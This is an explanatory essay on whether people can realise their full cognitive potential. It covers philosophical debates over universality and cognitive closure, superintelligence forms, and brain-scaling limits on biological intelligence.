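# Human cognitive potential, the ceiling on biological intelligence, and the comparison with machines

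## What cognitive potential means and why some argue nobody reaches it

Cognitive potential is what a person could come to know or do, beyond what they already know and can do. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who explained growth and change as a thing becoming what it had the potential to be. It still appears in school reports and policy speeches, which describe children as having potential that somebody must help them fulfil. Psychologists have tried to measure how far training can improve a person's abilities, and neuroscientists have asked how much information a brain can hold. Since the mid-twentieth century, when computers began to do things previously considered intelligent, people have also asked whether the limits on human thought apply to all thought or only to thought in brains.

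Some people argue that nobody ever realises their full cognitive potential because a brain is small and slow, and that machines escape this limit because they need not fit inside a skull. Whether the conclusion about people is trivial, false or unproven depends on what "potential" means.

*Capacity* is how much a brain or machine can hold or process at once. The psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised widely used intelligence tests, took the word literally in a 1935 chapter. He wrote that its general meaning is "cubical contents", as in the capacity of a skull or a pair of lungs. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, Eric Turkheimer disagrees with the conclusion Wechsler went on to draw about intelligence, and regards the chapter as a turning point in the history of IQ testing. The analogy is hard to use because a patient can blow into a tube to measure lung volume in litres,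 but no similar device measures the capacity of a mind.

*Bandwidth* is how much information passes into, out of or through a system each second. Information is measured in *bits*, and one bit is the information gained by settling a choice between two equally likely options. Finding the right door among eight equally likely ones takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines* (Dresp-Langley, 2021) describes information as a means of resolving uncertainty and cites many findings that people take longer to respond as the number of bits increases.

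### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A brain has a fixed capacity and a limited bandwidth.
2. What a person could come to know or do exceeds what that capacity and bandwidth allow.
3. So nobody realises their full cognitive potential.
4. A machine lacks the constraint in step 1, because its builders can give it more hardware and faster connections.
5. So machines are not bound in the same way.

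Step 5 does not depend on step 3, because someone could reject every claim about people's unrealised potential and still hold that machines have more room to grow. In practice, different people have argued for each half of the argument.

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick made an early physical argument for a limit on human cognitive potential. They wrote that the brain evolved from structures that "constrain its ultimate potential". The size of dendrites and axons (the branches through which nerve cells receive and send signals), together with the blood vessels alongside them, limits how much the brain can store and process. They concluded that the human brain is at or near its limit. This conclusion is about how high human potential goes and leaves open whether anyone falls short of it.

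Luke Muehlhauser states the machine half of the argument most plainly in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a short chapter of an e-book about superhuman AI. He argues that the human level of intelligence is an accident of evolution rather than a natural stopping place, set by such things as the slow firing of neurons and "how large a skull can fit through a primate's birth canal". Skull size and metabolism limit the number of neurons, whereas "AIs could be built on the scale of buildings or cities or larger", and when engineers can no longer shrink their circuits they can add more of them.

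Besides room, Muehlhauser's list includes long chains of sequential steps, better reasoning, a machine's access to its own workings, and signal speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at seventy-five metres per second or slower, and Muehlhauser says machines can send them about four million times faster. That figure equals the speed of light divided by seventy-five metres per second. It compares how fast signals travel, which is different from how fast a person or machine understands them.

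*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, restates the argument more carefully. It lists advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow as computers improve. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and more hardware speeds up their internal processing. Their working memory (the material a mind keeps in use at one moment) can be much larger than a person's, and operators can move a program to a better computer or copy it, memories included. Genewein and colleagues therefore doubt that AI would level off around the human level, though they claim this only for groups of AI systems working together. This qualification matters because a large group of machines is not obviously comparable to one person. They also insist that such systems would still face limits of physics, of logic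 and of the time that real experiments take, which is why step 5 is worded "not bound *in the same way*".

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) is the closest scholarly work to the whole argument, but it reaches a rather different conclusion. It starts from limits that any proponent of step 1 would recognise. People have limited time, they have "a single brain with fixed computational capacity", and they cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Machines need not share any of these limits. Griffiths treats the limits as an explanation of the character of human intelligence rather than as a shortfall. People learn from few examples because a person who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to see them. People break problems into parts because they have limited computation.

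Griffiths's best illustration is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a shortest solution from every scrambled position, never more than twenty moves, but those solutions form a gigantic lookup table with little underlying structure. The fastest human solvers need around fifty moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. People developed these rather impressive methods because their brains are limited. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's related argument that people must build deep models of the world and of each other because they communicate through a narrow channel, and that machines with wide channels may never need to. Training on human text may make up some of the difference, but it is unclear how much.

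So step 1 can be true and important without anybody's potential going to waste. The trouble starts at step 2.

### Two readings of "could"

The ceiling reading defines potential as the most a particular brain can do, given good health, good teaching and enough effort. A *ceiling* is a level of performance that a given kind of system cannot exceed, however anyone trains it. The brain's fixed capacity then sets a person's potential, so it cannot explain why the person falls short of it. A one-litre jug does not fall short of its potential by holding only a litre. Step 2 contradicts itself on this reading, because it implies that a person can do more than their brain can.

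Most people probably still end up below their ceilings, but something other than brain size must explain why. McGinn, in *Potentiality*, separates potentiality, which is a kind of power, from possibility, which is a way things could be. Someone may have the potential to become a concert pianist but no real possibility of becoming one, because there are no pianos to practise on and no teachers. Hunger, bad schools and a preference for football can have the same effect. In McGinn's converse case, someone with no innate talent lacks the potential to become a concert pianist but might become one through suitable brain surgery. This case shows that the ceiling reading assumes "this brain" stays the same brain.

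Now suppose instead that potential is everything open to a person at the start of life: every language a newborn could grow up speaking, every science and craft they could take up. On this open-options reading a shortfall is certain. It is also unsurprising, because two quite different claims are easy to run together here:

- For each field, this person could master it.
- This person could master every field.

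Any ticket in a raffle could win, and it does not follow that all of them could.

Eighty years of sixteen waking hours a day come to about 467,000 hours. If mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, a figure used here only for illustration, a lifetime has room for at most 46 fields, with no time left for meals, friends or infancy. Someone who studies four hours a day from the age of ten to the age of seventy gets 87,600 hours, enough for eight fields. The 10,000-hour figure is rough, but time would still limit how much a person could learn if the true figure were much lower. At 1,000 hours per language, an entire waking life is enough for 467 of the roughly seven thousand languages that people now speak.

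Brain size does not affect this calculation, since a larger brain adds no hours to the day. A better brain might learn each field faster, but the list of fields is open-ended and other people keep adding to it. Even a learner of unlimited speed would face options that exclude one another. For example, nobody can grow up with both Finnish and Tamil as their only first language. Step 3 is therefore true on the open-options reading, and it would be true of a person with a brain of any size.

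The main defect in the human half of the argument is that no single reading of "potential" supports both of its claims. Its proponents need the open-options reading to make it certain that everyone falls short, and the ceiling reading to make the brain's capacity determine a person's potential.

A proponent could try to repair the argument by separating capacity from bandwidth. Perhaps a brain can store more than a lifetime of experience could supply. If S is the brain's storage in bits, r is the rate at which it takes in information worth keeping, and T is the time available (about 1.7 billion waking seconds), then whenever r × T is smaller than S, slow intake leaves part of the store empty until death. This hypothesis is reasonable and could in principle be checked (one recent estimate puts the throughput of human behaviour near 10 bits per second). But it changes the subject a little,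 from what a person could learn to how much a brain could store. The person could never have filled the unused storage, because their own brain takes in information too slowly. If potential means what the person could come to know, r × T belongs in the definition of the ceiling.

Both readings of potential also apply to machines. On the ceiling reading, a computer's potential is fixed by its memory, program and speed, as a brain's is. On the open-options reading, a computer also falls short of its potential, because no finite machine can learn everything open to it, and extra hardware adds to what it could have learned. Machines are therefore no better than people at realising their potential, but they differ in how high the ceiling may go and in whether an owner can raise it.

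Machines can also draw on more time than people can, which explains some of the advantage people credit to machines not having to fit inside a skull. Griffiths notes that everything a person learns must come from well under a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would take over 5,000 years to read aloud without a pause at 150 words a minute. At the same rate, a person who spent all 467,000 waking hours of a lifetime listening would hear about 4.2 billion words, roughly one per cent of that.

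### Aristotle, perfection and the myths of potential

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Immanuel Kant argued that the human capacities connected with reason can develop fully only in the species, not in the individual. Reason needs trial, practice and instruction, he wrote, and "a single man would have to live excessively long" to learn to make full use of all his capacities. Because life is short, each generation has to pass its enlightenment on to the next.

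This argument rests on a premise about purpose, not brain size. Kant assumed that all of a creature's natural capacities are destined to develop completely, and worried that human capacities would otherwise exist mostly in vain. Without that assumption, an undeveloped capacity is not a failure. Kant's account of how capacities develop has held up better than his thesis about their purpose. Griffiths gives a similar account of culture, in which teaching, writing and the division of labour let people accumulate more than one lifespan could supply. *Less is More* (2025) adds a second limit, energy, to the short lifespan. Its hypothesis is that scarce energy forced the brain to compute with few resources, while the threat of early death pushed people to find workable solutions quickly.

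The idea that a capacity ought to be fulfilled comes from Aristotle. He thought each kind of thing has a natural end towards which it moves, as an acorn moves towards being an oak. He also held that the actual is better than the merely potential, which is unfinished. Seeing is better than having the power to see, and a building is better than the capacity to build. *The Perfectibility of Man* (Passmore, 1970), a history of three thousand years of argument over whether human beings can become perfect, traces how realising one's potentialities became one of the standard definitions of perfection. People who describe unfulfilled potential as a kind of failure are drawing on Aristotle's idea, usually without accepting his account of nature.

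Passmore thinks the account is weak. Sculptors and doctors have ends to pursue because societies set those tasks and train people for them, but a human being as such may well have no end. The account also seems to imply that a man who is potentially a liar perfects himself by becoming an accomplished one. Defenders of the definition had to reply that evil is nothing actual. Augustine called it merely the lack of something good, and Descartes said much the same of blindness and error. Passmore finds it quite surprising how often believers in perfectibility assumed that all potentialities are for good. That assumption fails on the open-options reading, because the options open to a newborn include every fraud the newborn might grow up to commit, and it is better that nobody realises them all.

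The slip between *each* and *every* also has a long history. William Godwin, the philosophical anarchist, argued that every person has talents that, rightly directed, would make them skilled in the occupation that suits them, and he took this as a reason to think humanity perfectible. Passmore replies that being able to perfect oneself at one task does not mean being able to perfect oneself at every task a human being faces. An accomplished accountant may be a poor public speaker. Plato's ideal republic avoids this difficulty, but only by giving each citizen one job and forbidding the rest.

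Passmore distinguishes eight things that "man is perfectible" might mean, from mastering one task to becoming godlike. The highest standards describe a being that lacks nothing, so any finite creature fails them by definition. Moralists who saw this tended to add a "relative" perfection that people might reach. Similarly, the open-options reading of cognitive potential sets a standard that no finite learner could meet, while the ceiling reading sets one scaled to the learner.

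*Of Human Potential* (1985), by the Harvard philosopher of education Israel Scheffler, is the fullest attempt to clarify the word "potential". Scheffler rejects three myths that survive from Aristotle's idea of fixed essences. The myth of fixed potentials holds that a child either has or lacks a given potential, and that a good enough examiner can detect it. The myth of harmonious potentials holds that a person can realise all their potentials together, so education is a technical problem that involves no value choices. The myth of uniformly valuable potentials holds that every potential is worth realising. Scheffler's objection is the one Passmore's liar illustrates, since people have the potential to become criminals as well as mathematicians. Scheffler thinks these myths matter in practice, because teachers and counsellors who attribute potential to one child and deny it to another can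 determine what happens to both.

Scheffler does not want to abolish the word. The chapter *Education and the Language of Potential* opens by observing that lacking a potential rules out its realisation, while having it guarantees nothing. What follows from having a potential depends on which of three notions a speaker has in mind:

| Scheffler's term | What it means to have the potential | Why it might go unrealised |
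|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Nothing, such as disease or malnutrition, blocks the person from acquiring the trait | The way was clear, but nobody taught it or the person never took it up |
| Propensity | If certain conditions hold, the person is likely to develop the trait | The conditions never held |
| Capability | If the person chooses to do what is necessary, they are likely to succeed | The person chose otherwise |

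Scheffler uses "capacity" to mean the absence of an obstacle, not how much a brain can hold. The right-hand column applies these notions to the question of shortfall, and none of its entries involves brain size. If a person's brain is too small for some achievement, that is an obstacle, so in Scheffler's sense they never had the potential for it. If their brain is not too small, the explanation for the shortfall lies with teaching, circumstances or choice. Under all three independent definitions of "potential", step 1 does not support step 3.

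The myth of fixed potentials also bears on the word "fixed" in step 1. A person's potential can change a good deal while their brain stays the same size. A ten-year-old who has not learned algebra is not ready to learn calculus this month, but may be at fifteen. *Rethinking Human Potential From a Talent Development Perspective* describes a general shift in thinking about gifted children, from seeing potential as fixed and mainly inherited to seeing it as malleable, incremental and dependent on many factors inside and outside the person. If that is right, any claim that someone fell short of their potential must specify the age at which they had it, because their potential may have been different at birth, at ten and at fifty.

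### Which steps evidence can settle

A *plateau* is a level at which a person's improvement has stopped, and it may or may not be a ceiling. An office typist who types seventy words a minute for twenty years without getting faster has reached a plateau. The typist's fingers may be unable to move any faster, or nobody may ever have asked for eighty words a minute.

The standard equation for growth with a limit shows why it is hard to see a ceiling coming. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it while discussing how AI capability might rise and then level off:

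dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the level reached so far, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the pace, and K is the height of the plateau. When A is one per cent of K, the subtracted term removes only one per cent of the growth, so the curve looks exponential. At half of K the term removes half the growth, and at K growth stops. The early part of the curve therefore gives almost no information about K. Ord allows that the upper limit on a system's capability could be conceptual or practical, and that it could lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point. The equation describes the levelling-off but does not explain it, so a flat stretch in a person's or a machine's test scores is not enough on its own to establish a ceiling.

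Step 1 is entirely empirical. Anatomists and experimenters have to find out how much a brain can hold, how fast it takes in information, and whether training changes either. Step 4 is partly uncertain. A computer can clearly be larger than a head, but whether adding hardware keeps increasing its ability is a question for engineering and physics.

Step 2, by contrast, is a contradiction on the ceiling reading and a matter of counting hours on the open-options reading, so no experiment would improve it. Related empirical questions are still worth asking, such as how high a given person's ceiling is, how close people come to it, what keeps them below it, and whether Francis Galton was right to claim in the nineteenth century that everyone has a fixed personal maximum that training soon reveals. The evidence could show that most people have a great deal left to gain, or very little.

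There may also be truths that a human mind could not grasp even with unlimited time and paper. That would be a different kind of ceiling from a lack of time, and so far mostly philosophers have argued for it.

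## Philosophical arguments over whether some ideas lie beyond any human mind

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether human minds have limits of kind as well as limits of degree. A schoolchild who runs out of time in an arithmetic exam has reached a limit of degree, because a few more minutes would have been enough. A dog that cannot learn the rules of chess seems to have reached a limit of kind, because extra time would not help. Defenders of *universality* claim that a mind with enough time and external memory can understand anything that can be understood, while defenders of *cognitive closure* claim that some truths lie outside what a given kind of mind can grasp.

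### Deutsch's case for universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues for universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, contains the main passages. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people lack something that no automation could supply, then the world is not explicable, a claim he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

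The part about speed and memory rests on work by Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine modelled on a clerk doing sums. It has a strip of paper divided into squares, a marker on one square, and a finite table of rules. Each rule fixes what to write in the current square, which way to move, and which rule to use next. To add one to a binary number, the machine starts at the right-hand digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it reaches 1100 (twelve) in three steps.

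Turing then showed that one such machine can compute anything the others can, by reading another machine's table of rules from the strip and following it. A person can do this too, because following each rule only requires recognising a symbol and looking up an entry. So a person with enough paper, time and patience can compute anything a computer can.

A person needs external memory, such as paper, to match a Turing machine, because a brain alone can be in only finitely many states. A device with a fixed number of states cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets is properly matched, because it eventually runs out of states to record how many are open. One commenter on Deutsch's passages objected that no human has the infinite memory of a true Turing machine. Another answered that people can make more memory whenever they need it, which is all that any finite calculation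 requires.

Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is a form of computation, so human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to think as generally as a person) can think. He adds that only speed and memory could differ, and that technology can equalise both. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that if someone lacked the piece of brain needed for mathematical insight, or for love, an artificial device sending the same signals could replace it. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, though he thought the experiment would be highly immoral.

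Deutsch's guess that an ape's brain has room for a human mind weakens his answer to Rees. If the guess is right, chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory because they lack the right program, not because they lack speed or memory, and people might also lack the program needed to understand some ideas. Deutsch recognises that universality depends partly on software. He thinks people became general-purpose explainers in a single jump, and allows that other levels of generality are conceivable, but says he knows of no plausible argument for them. His view is a reasonable conjecture, but it does not follow from anything Turing proved.

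Patel also said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and could not add up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain damage, but they would have to want to, and some would first have to learn much of a culture. Patel was not persuaded. Deutsch's "can" is as broad as in the open-options reading of potential, so his claim is true of almost everyone but is little help in predicting what anyone will manage.

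### Running a program and understanding it

Turing's reasoning implies that a person could, in principle, simulate a far more capable mind with pencil and paper, one rule at a time. If that mind understood a theory, would the person simulating it understand the theory too?

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room suggests that a person can carry out a procedure without understanding it. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. His answers are fluent, but he has no idea what they mean. A common reply is that the whole system of man, instructions and paper understands Chinese. Even if it does, a commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out, the understanding belongs to the combination and not to the human brain, whereas universality was supposed to be about what people can understand.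 The same commenter says that as a kindergartner he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why he was doing it, but could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

Others in the discussion replied, correctly, that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. In the 2019 essay he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge, and he says these processes need creativity. But once he separates explaining from computing, Turing's result no longer shows that people can explain everything.

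In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish between understanding something in the sense of having a true theory of it and in the sense of intuitively grasping a theory of it. People can have either without the other. Astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth, for example, intuitively grasped a false theory.

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives a good example, the tesseract, which is a four-dimensional cube. Each of its corners has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Anyone can follow this, but probably nobody can picture the result. Turing's reasoning gives good support to the claim that people could write down, test and use any theory a machine could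 state, but much less to the claim that they could grasp it.

### McGinn and Chomsky on closure

*Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) gives the standard definition of cognitive closure, by which a mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the idea of an electron. The thing itself need not be strange, and another kind of mind might understand it easily. This is a problem for Deutsch's dilemma, because something can be explicable without being explicable to *us*.

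Limits that would stop any mind do not count as closure here. Vlerick and Boudry give the example of regions beyond the visible universe, which a cleverer alien in our position could not observe either. Deutsch accepts such limits too. He told Patel that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, and that if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, people could still understand the law without being able to calculate the function's value.

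McGinn illustrates closure with an imaginary "Humean mind", named after David Hume, which can form only ideas copied from its perceptions. It might watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of molecules. The world would always puzzle such a mind, even if nothing about the world were inherently puzzling.

McGinn thinks human beings are in that position with consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must explain how brains produce experience, and he considers two ways of finding it. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Observing a brain reveals things arranged in space, and McGinn cannot conceive of any spatial property that would make the connection intelligible. He also denies that scientists could infer P from what they observe. They form new concepts by extending familiar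 ones, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object, and they need only further physical concepts to explain physical data.

That last step is doubtful. Researchers who study consciousness compare brain recordings with what people say they experience, so their data already include experience. Physicists also work with quantum states, which are very different from anything visible. McGinn may be right that no theory of consciousness will feel satisfying, but Vlerick and Boudry reply that this concerns our grasp of the theory and does not show that nobody could find it.

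Noam Chomsky makes a more general case, separating *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. A shortage of memory alone does not make something a mystery. In *The Galilean Challenge*, published by Inference, he distinguishes a person's knowledge of arithmetic from the memory limits that hinder mental multiplication.

Chomsky's example, described in *Cognitive Capacity*, is a rat in a maze. Rats can learn very complicated mazes for a reward, but they cannot learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) up to the ninety-seventh. The maze has only 25 such turns, but the rat apparently cannot form the concept of a prime number, and being able to take notes would not help it. Chomsky considers it a truism that humans, as organisms, also have limits. The philosopher Jerry Fodor goes further.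 He argues that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts which thoughts it can have, so he regards the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent.

The rat example shows that some minds have limits of kind, but not that all minds do. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may resemble adding machines, which have rigid limits, while human thought resembles a universal computer, which can take on new tasks indefinitely. This possibility also answers Fodor, because a universal computer has a fixed structure and can still run any program, given enough memory. But this is an analogy, and nobody has shown that human concepts are as extensible as computer programs.

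### Dennett's reply and later ones

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) called the book's thesis embarrassing. He wrote that unaided brains probably cannot even grasp long division, but people have pencils, blackboards and computers. He objected that McGinn had set the limits of human thought without checking what those tools had made thinkable. McGinn had also said that a theory of consciousness would need a kind of concept that described neither experience nor brain tissue. Dennett thought the "software" level of description that cognitive scientists were already using fitted this requirement.

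Dennett was also unconvinced by the example of the monkey, because a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons and so is not at all baffled by them. He asked McGinn for a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely cannot understand the answer. McGinn had mentioned children, who can appreciate a problem before they are able to solve it, but they can gain that ability as they grow up.

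Another of Dennett's arguments uses Chomsky's views on language against him. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, describes ordinary language use as "typically innovative without bounds". Dennett asked why people who can understand infinitely many sentences could not understand the ones that state the solution. This argument does not work, because an infinite set can still leave things out, as the even numbers leave out 3. McGinn makes much the same point about questions in *Interrogative Closure*, where he says that people can ask infinitely many questions without being able to ask every one. He adds that being able to ask a question is a matter of degree.

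If McGinn is right about that, people could be closed to some things as the monkey is and never feel baffled, so their lack of bafflement would not be evidence that they are open to everything. But this point does not help him with consciousness, because people can easily ask about it. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* defends the comparison with animals differently, by distinguishing closure that involves language from closure that does not.

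Boudry and colleagues develop Dennett's point about tools by imagining alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens see that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum waves. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. This is a strong objection to the argument that humble evolutionary origins condemn people to permanent ignorance. It is weaker as evidence that no idea is beyond human minds, because a list of things people have come to understand could not include anything they are unable to think of.

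Boudry and colleagues also think that if human understanding has an outer limit, progress will slow as each advance becomes harder than the last, rather than stop abruptly. They say that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination of tools would bring people any closer to solving it. Nobody could meet that standard even if closure were true, so failing to meet it is only weak evidence against closure. It does count against McGinn's confidence, however, since he claimed to know in advance how the search for an explanation of consciousness would end.

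### A proof of a million steps

Even if human limits are only of degree, they can put some proofs out of a person's reach. Suppose a computer produces a correct proof with a million steps, each of which a person can check in one minute. According to universality, a person can follow it, but checking every step would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of forty-hour weeks. A proof of a billion steps would take eight thousand years. Someone who spent all 467,000 waking hours of a lifetime checking could finish only about 28 million steps.

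The reader also has to avoid mistakes. If they misjudge one step in ten thousand, they will make about a hundred errors over the whole proof. To have a 90 per cent chance of making none, they could misjudge only about one step in nine and a half million. Because people can keep only a few items in mind at once, they might also finish knowing that every step was valid without seeing why the theorem is true.

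A thousand people could each read a thousand steps of the proof and finish in about two working days. Together they would have read every step, though none of them would have read the whole proof. Boudry and colleagues would count this as collective understanding, as they do the discovery of the Higgs boson, whose details probably no single scientist fully understands. That seems a fair description of how science works, but it would not satisfy a mathematician who wanted to know why the theorem was true.

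The mathematician would do better to look for a shorter proof or a way to organise the long one. If the long proof broke into a thousand intermediate results, each stated in a line, someone who took their proofs on trust could read the outline in under seventeen hours. But a short proof may not exist. In any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computable formula based on a theorem's length can cap the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length, and Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no computer can do this. So in any such system, some theorems' shortest proofs are enormously longer than their statements.

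A limit of degree can therefore be as final for a particular person as a limit of kind. Deutsch's remedy is to give people better hardware. Someone whose thoughts ran ten thousand times faster could read the million steps in a hundred minutes. On the ceiling reading of potential, though, the faster brain would count as a different brain. The kindergarten commenter accepts that a slowly upgraded version of himself might understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it to his present self.

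### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides possible minds beyond the human level into three forms, summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's estimate that a millionfold speed-up would allow a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it is not necessarily faster.

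| Form | How it might handle the million-step proof | If universality is true | If some things are closed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Reads it in minutes or hours | Possible, and people could catch up with better hardware | Possible, but a fast human-like mind stays closed to the same things |
| Collective | Divides it among many readers | Possible, and people already work this way | Possible, but members who think like people share their blind spots |
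| Quality | Finds a short proof using an unfamiliar concept | Possible if people could eventually learn the concept | Possible even if people could never learn the concept |

Deutsch can accept more of this than one might expect, because Bostrom describes quality superintelligence in terms of what is possible "in practice", while universality is a claim about what people can do in principle. But he has to reject the possibility of a machine with ideas that no person could ever learn.

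McGinn argues, unusually, that even descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be unable to understand consciousness if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection, so more intelligence of the usual sort would not be enough. Fodor, discussing McGinn in *Too hard for our kind of mind* in the London Review of Books, wrote that people are either not smart enough for the problem or smart in the wrong way, and that these may be the same thing. The distinction matters to anyone hoping that a bigger brain or computer would solve the problem, because it could help only if people are not smart enough.

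### What the two views predict about AI

If universality is true, a person can in principle follow any result a machine reaches, given time, paper and a good enough explanation, so when nobody understands a result, it makes sense to keep looking for a better explanation. If closure is true, a machine might find a theory that people could test and use for centuries without grasping it, or form a concept that nobody could teach them.

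These predictions are hard to test. When people learn an idea from a machine, they show that they could understand that idea, but there may be others they can't. When they fail, they may have needed more time or a better teacher. The AI proofs of 2026, and attempts to teach chess grandmasters concepts taken from a chess program, are early test cases. The best evidence for closure would be a machine's theory that kept making correct predictions while generations of good teachers failed to teach it. Deutsch's position could be defended even then. He told Scientific American, in *Is Science Infinite?*, that nothing "worth understanding" will always remain a mystery, and anyone could say that a stubborn mystery was not worth understanding.

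The Spectator Australia reported that Deutsch also doubts that language models are the way to AGI. But according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would be convinced by a future system that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the answer. He thinks such a machine would be a person, with the same intellectual reach as any other.

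Arguments for cognitive closure give little support to the claim that machines can escape human limits by being larger than a brain. McGinn's limit comes from how a mind forms its concepts, so a computer the size of a city would also be unable to understand consciousness if it formed its concepts as people do. Fodor's argument applies to every finite system, including that computer. On either view, extra hardware alone adds only speed and memory. A machine built on different principles might have different limits, and people could then learn a good deal from it, but that advantage would come from its design rather than its size.

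## What brain anatomy and physics say about a biological ceiling

A bigger brain might add only speed and memory, but most people would welcome more of either. Over the past 2.5 million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in volume, from about the size of a chimpanzee's. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that this growth could continue for a while but would eventually stop being useful, because connections take up a larger share of the brain as it grows. He puts the turning point at about 3,500 cubic centimetres (cm³), two to three times the volume of a modern human brain.

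His argument depends on two kinds of brain tissue. *Grey matter* contains the bodies of nerve cells, or neurons, and their short local connections. *White matter* consists of the long axons that carry signals between distant regions, and it looks white because many axons are insulated with a fatty substance called myelin.

### Why a brain of twice the size would not be twice as good

If a brain doubled in volume and kept its shape, any two points in it would be about 26 per cent further apart, because lengths grow with the cube root of volume. Signals between them would take 26 per cent longer to arrive. Thicker axons would make up the lost time, but they need more energy and space. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian explains in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* that an axon of twice the width uses twice the energy and carries signals only about 40 per cent faster. Speed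 therefore rises roughly with the square root of width. By that rule, an axon spanning the doubled brain would have to be 59 per cent thicker to deliver signals as quickly as before. Because it would also be longer, it would use twice the energy and fill 3.2 times the space, while the brain's volume would only have doubled.

Myelin, the insulation around some axons, speeds up signals a good deal. The fastest axons carry signals across the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, in one to five milliseconds. Myelin also saves energy, but insulated axons take up more space.

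The number of connections is also a problem. If every unit in a network had its own line to every other, U units would require U × (U − 1) lines, counting each direction separately. Ten units would require 90 lines and twenty 380, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the number of lines. Real brains avoid this by leaving most pairs of units not directly connected. Hofman estimates that each small module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, so any two modules are about two connections apart on average.

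In species with larger brains, each neuron connects directly to a smaller fraction of the others. Larger brains also have more specialised areas, and their left and right halves differ more in what they do, which reduces the need for long connections. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this specialisation is a way of coping with the wiring problem and does not show that a brain is smarter. The remaining long connections still seem to matter. In a small 2009 study of 29 healthy people, those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory.

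Measurements of monkeys, apes and people show that white matter, the brain's wiring, grows faster than the brain as a whole. If V is the volume of the whole brain, grey matter grows as V^0.985, almost exactly in proportion, while white matter grows as V^1.241. Doubling V therefore multiplies grey matter by 1.98 and white matter by 2.36. White matter makes up 9 per cent of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35 per cent in a person. On Hofman's curve, it would make up about half of a 3,000 cm³ brain.

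### Hofman's largest useful brain

A brain also needs parts outside the cortex, such as the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and the brain stem, which controls breathing. Hofman calculates the room left for them by subtraction:

remaining volume = V − cortical grey matter − white matter

As a small brain grows, the cortex and its wiring take up only part of each added cubic centimetre, so the rest of the brain grows too. Their share of the added volume rises with brain size and reaches 100% at about 3,500 cm³. Beyond that size, the cortex can grow only if the rest of the brain shrinks. At about 8,750 cm³, a little over six times the present human volume, the cortex and its wiring would fill the whole brain. Hofman regards this as an absolute geometric limit that no primate would ever approach.

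In this calculation, the space for the parts outside the cortex peaks at a brain volume of 3,500 cm³. Hofman infers that processing power peaks there too, because a larger brain would integrate information less well despite having more cortical neurons. That is plausible, but the calculation does not establish it, since a brain might lose a little cerebellum and still gain processing power overall.

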